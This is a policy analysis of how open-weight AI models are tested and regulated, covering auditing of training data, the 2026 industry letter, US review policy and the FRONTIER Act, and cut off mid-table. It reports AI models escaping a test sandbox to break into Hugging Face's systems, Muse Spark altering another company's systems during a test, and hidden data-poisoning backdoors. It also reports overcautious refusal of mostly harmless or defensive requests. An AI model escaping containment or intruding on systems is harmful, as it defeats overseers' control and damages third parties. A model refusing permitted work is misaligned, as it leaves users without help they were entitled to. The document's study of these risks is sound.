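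Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from evidence that independent researchers can examine, not only from a developer's assurances. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, publishes its Olmo models with their training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

Ai2 has an interest in this argument, since it makes such models and wants American policy to support them. But it can point to studies that outsiders could hardly have done otherwise. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Olmo 3 to show that reworded copies of benchmark questions can make models appear to improve more than they have. Someone with only the weights could have seen the scores rise but only suspected why. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used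 Olmo models to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

The first of these studies is directly relevant to public evaluation. If an auditor suspects that a developer tuned a fully open model for public tests, the auditor can search the training data for the test questions instead of guessing from the gap between the model's scores on public and private tests.

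Apertus is a good example of what checkpoints add. Xu and colleagues measured how often the smaller model refused a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. It refused 3.6% of them after the first round of instruction training, 7.6% after the next stage, and 79% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The released model refuses 81.5%. An outsider with only the final weights could tell that Apertus is overcautious. Because the project also publishes a checkpoint for each stage and the pairs of answers, an outsider can see which stage caused most of the problem and look for the reason in the data.

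An auditor can also check the developer's account of its data. Xu and colleagues list every dataset with its version and licence, so anyone can see whether the list includes a supposedly excluded source. OpenAI described how it filtered gpt-oss's biology data, but outsiders cannot verify the result.

### Whether the published recipe made the model

An audit of the data is worth much less if the developer trained the model on different data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that outsiders have no practical way to rule this out. All four researchers work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus.

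A sceptical user of open-source software can often rebuild a program from its published code and compare the result with the developer's version bit by bit. Training a large language model is not repeatable in this way. The same code and data produce slightly different weights each time, so even an honest developer's model would fail the comparison.

Retraining would also take an enormous amount of computing. The main training of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, on up to 512 machines. An auditor with 100 such processors would need about 20 months. That would cover only the upgrade from Apertus 1.0, whose original training used several times as much energy. The supercomputing centre also upgraded the machines' operating system during the project, so an auditor would struggle to recreate the conditions.

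The second difficulty is finding problems in the data. Zingg and colleagues point out that a few poisoned documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger. Nobody can read trillions of words to find them, and automated tools often miss them. Few people have the expertise to try. If an auditor did find a backdoor, the developer could say that someone else had planted it on a website the project collected text from.

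The Apertus team ran into a harmless version of this difficulty. Its models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less common languages. The team checked its instruction-training data and found nothing that would teach the models this. It suspects the cause is text written by other models, which can pass on traits even when the text doesn't mention them. If developers with all the data and checkpoints can't explain a visible fault, an outside auditor has little chance of finding a deliberately hidden one.

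Engineers have proposed several ways to prove how a developer trained a model. The most promising may be attested training, in which the developer trains the model inside a sealed part of the hardware. The chip records a fingerprint of the training code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The code adds fingerprints of the data and the finished weights. Anyone can then compare these fingerprints with the published files, but the public could check the whole chain only if the data, code and weights were all public. Better hardware would therefore make full openness more valuable. Users would have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, the method has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

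Zingg and colleagues are right that full openness doesn't remove the need to trust the developer, though their argument matters most when the developer is dishonest. An honest developer with a badly designed filter or a contaminated benchmark has no reason to publish false data, and an auditor who searches the real data may well find the fault. A dishonest developer has more to hide than it would with a closed model, because any false recipe it publishes has to look plausible to everyone who examines it. Zingg and colleagues also accept that an auditor can retrain parts of a model as an approximate check. With Apertus, an auditor could train from one checkpoint on the published data and see whether the result resembles the next checkpoint.

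Openness also helps attackers. Models are often easier to misuse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and with open data an attacker can look up those languages. The Apertus team's results in Serbian suggest this would work, though an attacker could also find the weak languages by trying a few dozen.

### Who chooses the examiners

Z.ai chose the partners that tested GLM-5.3, and the Apertus project chose its three outside testers. Any developer that stages access could pick testers who depend on it for business, limit what they examine, or insist on approving what they publish, as OpenAI did with METR. Two of the three Apertus testers belong to the Swiss federal government, which also funds ETH Zurich and EPFL. A bad result would have embarrassed their own government, though that doesn't make their findings wrong.

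Zingg and colleagues accept that selective access limits the scrutiny a model receives but think it may be enough for a regulator. They imagine a country where a government auditor must approve every model before the public can use it. A developer could show the auditor its data, code and weights under a confidentiality agreement and allow unannounced checks later. The public still couldn't judge the model for itself. People could also trust the auditor's approval more than they should, because the auditor can't confirm that the code and data it inspected produced the model.

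Such an auditor would answer the objection only if the developer couldn't choose it. Until then, open-weight developers have one advantage over closed ones, which is that anyone with the means can repeat the chosen testers' work once the weights are out. A tester that approved a dangerous model risks its reputation and so has a reason to be careful, although repeat tests would come too late to stop the release. Others will know which claims to check only if the developer has published who tested the model, what they tested and what they found. The Apertus project has published most of this, but Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 includes no result that later testers could compare with their own.

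## The industry letter of July 2026 against restrictions on open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a three-page letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models and argued that openness may make AI safer, because more people can look for a model's faults. They did not promise to look for those faults themselves before releasing a model.

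### What prompted the letter

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model unsettled Silicon Valley because it approached the performance of frontier American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon said the government could sanction Chinese developers of open-weight models. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

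Officials had considered restrictions several times before, according to an Axios report of 20 July summarised by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Commerce Department thought about putting Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have cut American companies off from the labs' models unless they had a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

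Most of these plans concerned Chinese models, but the letter defends open weights in general. The signatories had some reason for this broader defense. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates of open models said that if the government treated distillation as theft, it could end up restricting independently developed models.

### What the signatories ask for and concede

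The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique. They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying of closed models.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. People who want tests before release start from the same fact. The signatories conclude only that prohibition is the wrong response, and they don't discuss anything between a ban and an unrestricted release, such as a required test, a staged release or a duty to report results.

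The signatories treat evaluation mainly as a benefit of openness and as something for governments to fund. They neither accept nor reject a duty to test a model, publish the results or let outsiders check them. Signatories might disagree about whether a required test that delayed a release would be a "premature restriction" or a reasonable precaution, and the letter's vagueness on this point probably made it easier to sign.

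### Who signed, and when

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. The version of the letter that Nvidia published has the same 25 names, including Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, 25–26 July, according to Axios. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days after the launch. The August version lists about 270, including Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not listed in either version.

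The August version is still dated 24 July, which probably explains why some later articles count later signatories among the original ones. PPC Land gives that date for all 77 names. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* lists the chip company AMD as a launch signatory, but AMD isn't in the first version.

The letter's text did not change as more signatories joined. Two days before it appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson called for a national framework that would let the United States evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI then signed the letter, which does not mention such a framework.

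### The argument from many examiners

The signatories' safety argument has four steps:

1. Closed models are not inherently safe. Attackers can breach or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.
2. If advanced AI depends on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure.
3. Open weights let a broad community of researchers and developers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards.
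4. Open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy, so AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test the models.

The first two steps are sound, but they only show that closed models need scrutiny too, because a closed model's faults don't make an open-weight model safer.

The comparison with software is weaker than the signatories suggest. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read a trillion weights this way. If a researcher finds that a day of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the researcher may have no correction to publish, and people who want the harmful version will keep it anyway. Open-source software also has trust problems. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC pointed out in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* that people have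 often slipped malicious code into open projects, and asked how anyone validates work that volunteers do for free.

The third step has the best evidence. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told IT Brew that open development lets independent researchers review each other's solutions and catch blind spots. CAISI checked GLM-5.2 in this way, and university researchers did the same with Ai2's Olmo 3.

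But a model can be open to inspection without anyone having inspected it. Hugging Face hosts far more models than researchers could study closely. Someone who does study a model may test its accuracy in French but not its knowledge of pathogens. A hospital choosing an open-weight model would need to know who had tested it, for what, and with what result.

The public also can't examine weights until the developer publishes them. The argument that many people can examine open weights is therefore a good reason to support research on published models, but it is little help in deciding whether a developer should publish a particular model.

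Five of the ten popular developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues signed the letter: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of these, only OpenAI had reported testing a tampered version of its model before release. The survey covers models from 2025, so the others may have done more since.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This demand is compatible with testing before release if a laboratory test showing that a model can cause a harm counts as demonstrating it. If someone has to be harmed first, the protection will come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

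### Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model

The signatories' other safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. An attack on Hugging Face, a signatory, soon became the standard example. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the attackers had done.

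Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to a company statement quoted by The Stack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data in-house. It later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

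The incident is good evidence that a capable open-weight model can help a defender in an emergency. It does not support the argument from many examiners, because Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work and did not need to study its weights. The same lack of refusals could help an attacker, since GLM-5.2 also refused none of CAISI's attack-writing tasks.

Hugging Face also had little public evidence about the model when it chose it. An attacker's log can contain text meant to mislead a model that reads it, so resistance to hijacking matters a great deal for this work. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on hijacking resistance, and CAISI did not publish its results until the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

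Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less. Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation already take part in Project Glasswing, which tests Anthropic's Mythos model in cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, drew a similar lesson from the attack and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for special access and may not want to send its security logs to a supplier.

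### Anthropic's challenge and the reply

Anthropic answered the letter on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

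Amodei disagreed on safety. He doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

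Amodei's word "necessarily" overstates the signatories' confidence. They write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

Nvidia answered this kind of criticism the same day in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The company accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that these risks remain in closed systems and that secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers. It wants openness to come with strong safeguards, rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs. Red Hat, a software company that signed the letter, adds that proprietary models caused the Hugging Face incident and open-weight models were critical to resolving it.

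These replies are about cybersecurity and don't answer Amodei's point about biology. A defender with a good model can find and fix a software flaw within days, at least on systems that someone maintains, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly, even with a good model. Whether openness favours defenders probably depends on the field, and the Hugging Face incident can't settle the question outside cybersecurity.

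Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions, but it can settle only part of them. SecureBio, for example, could measure how well a model troubleshoots work with viruses. It would be much harder to measure whether vaccine researchers or terrorists would gain more from that ability, because that depends on how many of each there are and what else they need. The test would still give a regulator a better basis for a decision than a general belief about openness.

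Amodei also says that the testing he proposes would have to be global to be effective, which means that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks agreement is possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without such an agreement, an American rule would bind Nvidia but not Moonshot, and anyone could still download Kimi K3.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

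Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. The alliance started with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. By 4 August, it had more than 120 members. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it had joined on 19 October.

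Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although Meta had signed the letter on the first day. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said only that several big companies had not joined and that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more.

The launch post calls for rigorous evaluation but doesn't require a member to test its own models before release or publish what it finds. Members contribute tools instead, and Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens. Several could help with evaluation:

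- Nvidia's Garak checks a language model for data leaks and jailbreaks.
- Microsoft's PyRIT automates red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Microsoft's RAMPART turns the results of red teaming and real incidents into tests that developers can repeat.
- An evaluation by the software company Cognition measures alignment and security risks in models built on open-source ones.

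These tools make testing cheaper, so developers have one less excuse for skipping it. A small developer could run Garak before publishing a model, but an outsider wouldn't know whether it did.

The alliance's main proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to the confidential system through which the American aviation industry reports safety problems to NASA. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and a neutral body would warn those affected, look for repeated failures and publish advice, and possibly reusable tests. The scheme would treat open and closed systems alike and would not assign blame. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, published on 4 August. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be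 built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments.

SAFE could be valuable because companies are more likely to admit failures if the reports stay confidential. But the scheme deals with incidents after they happen, and the public would see the lessons rather than the reports. SAFE wouldn't show whether a developer had tested a model before publishing its weights.

Some security specialists doubt that the alliance will change much. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Infosecurity Magazine that once people run a model on their own hardware, they can modify or remove its safety controls like any other software. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suspects that many such initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments do. Weatherford came close to confirming this in October, when he said that Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this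 conversation" about new AI laws. Companies with that motive can still build useful tools, but the motive is a reason to examine what they have committed to.

### Where the companies stand

Nearly all the companies in the debate oppose a ban. They disagree much more about testing, and the most detailed proposals come from developers of closed models.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July, ten days before the letter. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that developers would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Formal rules could follow if the tests worked. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that the scheme would cover open and closed frontier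 models from any country. The leading AI labs would fund the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version, unlike OpenAI's, required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings.

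| Company | Restrictions on open weights | Required testing or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes blanket restrictions; signed at launch | Calls for rigorous evaluation but proposes no duty in the letter or the alliance's launch post |
| Meta | Opposes premature restrictions; signed at launch | Signed a letter that contains no duty to test or publish |
| Microsoft | Opposes premature restrictions; signed at launch and calls open-weight models essential to a healthy AI ecosystem | Shares testing tools through the alliance; signed a letter that contains no duty to use them |
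| Hugging Face | Opposes premature restrictions; signed at launch | Helped to draft a scheme for confidential incident reports |
| OpenAI | Signed on the first weekend; says Chinese progress is no argument against openness | Wants a national framework for evaluating new models; backed a state bill without required independent tests |
| Google | Signed on the first weekend; supports a "secure and open" ecosystem | Its AI chief proposes tests before release, voluntary at first, for open and closed frontier models |
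| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposes a ban but wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation | Wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |

Opposing a ban is consistent with favouring required testing, and Google does both. The letter's many signatures therefore don't show that the industry rejects testing. The federal review that followed excluded open-weight models, so the signatories have not yet had to say whether they would accept a test that applied to them.

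In September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own for late 2026 or early 2027, according to a Hindi-language article by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The companies had not decided whether the body would evaluate models itself.

### What each company stands to gain

All seven companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computing power to run them. Hugging Face's business depends on developers being free to share models. Much of Meta's standing among AI developers comes from its Llama models. Each would probably lose something if the government restricted open weights.

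Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes directly with cheap open-weight ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. OpenAI and Google have interests on both sides, since they earn money from closed models and also publish open-weight ones. Mandatory testing would suit all three better than it would their smaller rivals, because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

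A testing rule could reduce this advantage by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, as Amodei supports. That exemption would cover most open-weight developers. A small company that trained a frontier model would still pay the full cost of testing, unless the government ran the tests itself, as CAISI and UK AISI already do for some Chinese models.

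## The US voluntary review that left out open-weight models

The federal government was considering tests for open-weight models two years before the industry letter. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the president not to limit them for the time being, but to watch for evidence of danger and keep the option of restricting later models. In 2026, the Trump administration set up a programme to test powerful models before release, but the programme covered only closed models.

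### The advice of 2024

NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also feared that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to decide. It therefore proposed that officials choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses in case a model crossed a threshold.

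NTIA planned to get much of its warning about open-weight models by studying closed models, because open-weight models usually match them later. It wanted the government to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, or require them where it had the authority. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up. By most of the 2026 measurements, that runway is about half a year.

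NTIA also asked the government to define which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible. That is close to what supporters of public evaluation want now. But NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, so the plan depended on building expertise that federal agencies didn't have.

### The June order and the accusations against Moonshot

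President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order also directed agencies to develop benchmarks for cyber capabilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. According to ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity tests*, the order directed agencies including the Treasury and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security to negotiate testing agreements with developers.

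While officials worked out the details, Kimi K3 drew their attention to Chinese open-weight models. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how many Blackwell chips the government thinks Moonshot has. Bloomberg had separately reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

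A safety test would do little to settle either accusation. Testers can find out whether Kimi K3 can attack a company network, but the result wouldn't show which chips Moonshot used. Investigators would need purchase records to check the accusation about chips, and probably the American companies' logs to check the one about distillation. The accusations mattered to the review mainly because they helped prompt the industry's campaign for open weights.

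### The decision of 4 August

On 4 August, White House officials discussed the testing framework with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The officials said the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to two people familiar with the discussions. This account comes from Reuters and appears in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*.

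*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the exemption was for open models made by American companies. Bloomberg reported that Chinese open models would be exempt too. The two accounts are compatible because, according to Ramkumar's sources, the framework applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and so did not cover Chinese models.

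The exemption may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models. The next steps the White House announced in December concerned a separate agreement with six companies.

The framework's exact requirements are hard to know because the White House decided to show it only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026). It was still unpublished around 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of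 the preview. Nvidia and Meta had attended the August meeting, but a start-up that publishes weights would have had to rely on news reports to learn that it was exempt.

The secrecy also limits what the public can learn about the closed models the framework covers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) describes the order's benchmark as classified. If the administration had included open-weight models on the same terms, it might have learned more about them, but outsiders still couldn't have checked the method.

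The public has since lost another source of federal test results. CAISI, which had assessed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why. The agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the administration had asked the agency's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the arrangement will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring more money. Two years after NTIA warned about capacity, the agency would probably struggle to test many more models even if the administration dropped the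 exemption.

### Why the administration exempted open weights

The administration hasn't published its reasons for leaving out open-weight models. In the week of the decision, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that it wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. That argument applies to fixed rules for any model, so it doesn't explain why the administration would ask for tests of closed models alone.

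The Washington Examiner article offers a more specific defence, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles, security properties and relationships with the government, so treating them identically would create "paperwork without producing equal protection". These differences are real, but the main one is that nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to test them before release.

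The exemption might matter little at first, because the framework is for models with the best hacking skills and open-weight models are some months behind. A capability threshold alone would leave them out for now. The exemption will make a difference only when an open-weight model becomes good enough at hacking to qualify, which is when testing it would be most useful.

Lobbying probably contributed to the exemption. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks their campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

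On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators urged Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese ones appeared cheaper, easier to access and more predictable. The passages Reuters quotes don't mention the exemption, but it could add to the imbalance that worried the senators. An American company with a leading closed model may have to wait up to 30 days for its test, while Moonshot does not. The senators' proposal would leave that difference in place because it too concerns American models.

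Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the proposal would become part of the June order or remain a separate plan.

### Whether reviewing a modifiable model is pointless

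Opponents of testing open-weight models often argue that it would be pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, sometimes within minutes, so criminals won't use the version that testers approved. MacCarthy gives an example that seems to support this argument. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was accurate.

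He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. The comparison is fairly weak. A company with a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning or cut off a customer who misuses it. Distillation gives an attacker a new model, which may be less capable than the original. Defenders of review should concede that safeguards on open weights are easier to remove.

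A review can measure an open-weight model's capability even though its safeguards are easy to remove. If testers remove the refusals first, as they did with gpt-oss and Apertus 1.5, the result still applies after release. The federal tests were meant to assess hacking skills, so the ease of removing safeguards is a good reason to test versions without them rather than to exclude open-weight models.

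Someone also has to be able to act on the result. Suppose testers find that a model due for release in 30 days can break into a program that thousands of hospitals use. The new clearinghouse could warn the program's maker, which might have a fix ready before the weights come out, but many hospitals would take more than a month to install it. A closed model's developer could block such attacks in the meantime, while an open-weight model's developer could only delay the release or accept the danger. Thirty days' notice is therefore more useful for open-weight models and more likely to be too short.

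A voluntary review would help only if the developer agreed to delay release. MacCarthy wants reviews to be mandatory and backed by a ban on models that fail. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng making the usual objection, that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them.

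He is most convincing about the largest models. Few people own enough hardware to run Kimi K3, so a ban on hosting it would stop many people from using it. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end processor, so a hosting ban would have much less effect on someone who already had a copy. Cloud companies would also have to recognise a banned model after a customer had renamed and fine-tuned it. Cursor built its product on a Kimi model without saying so, which suggests that this can be difficult.

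MacCarthy also points out that governments ban guns although some criminals still get them. But nobody can copy a gun for free and send it abroad. His other examples, pirated films and child sexual abuse material, are closer to open-weight models because they are also files. Laws against them deter many people without making the files disappear. Such deterrence would be worthwhile for a model that helps with fraud, since fewer users would mean fewer victims. It would be much less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, because one determined group with a copy might be enough.

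MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach companies, customers and data centres abroad, and he proposes cooperation with China. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter its market. The threat of exclusion would work best against developers that earn money from American customers, and less well against those that mainly want people to download their weights.

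The current framework would not support such a ban. Its guidelines bar officials from using it to restrict open models after release, according to AInauten's *Trump's AI testing plan is limited and vague*, a summary of an Axios report. Adding open-weight models to the tests would therefore give officials a warning but no means of enforcement if a developer released the model anyway.

### Meta's Muse Spark

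MacCarthy finds it senseless that publishing a model's weights should exempt it from the testing expected of a closed model, and he uses two versions of Meta's Muse Spark as his example. Meta released the closed version 1.1 through an API on 9 July. On 5 August, it disclosed that the model had altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had reached the internet because Irregular, the outside company running the test, had set up the test incorrectly. When MacCarthy wrote on 13 August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2.

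The contrast is sharp in principle, because the exemption would apply to the release that Meta couldn't reverse.

In practice, the federal review might have tested neither version. Muse Spark 1.1 was already public when officials presented the framework, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its models because the framework was aimed at state-of-the-art hacking skills. The exemption would matter if Meta built a model with such skills, since that model would face a government test if Meta kept the weights private but not if it published them. A company probably wouldn't publish a valuable model just to avoid a voluntary test, but the policy shouldn't reward it for doing so.

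An outside company was already testing Muse Spark without any federal programme, and the test itself caused the breach. People could then use the model for almost four weeks before Meta told them about the breach. A duty to publish test results at release might have helped those users more than a confidential government test.

### What the White House Accord asks

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their own models. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these commitments:

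- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

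According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the controls will cover cybersecurity and biology, and the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Every signatory except Anthropic has published model weights. SpaceX did so through xAI, the maker of the Grok models, with which it merged in early 2026. Neither account of the December meeting mentions a separate commitment for open-weight models, such as testing them without safeguards before release, or a promise to publish the auditors' findings. Nvidia's auditor could still examine how the company tests its open-weight Nemotron models, if Nvidia includes that in the audit. But the controls on what a model can access would do little about downloaded copies.

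The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and none of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models has signed.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties and has no exemption for open weights. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the thresholds, with revenue and spending measured over three years.

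| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents to the government, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; register with the government; have an independent audit each year and publish it with redactions |
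| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside organisation that judges at least every six months whether the developer controls its risks adequately; publish those assessments with redactions |

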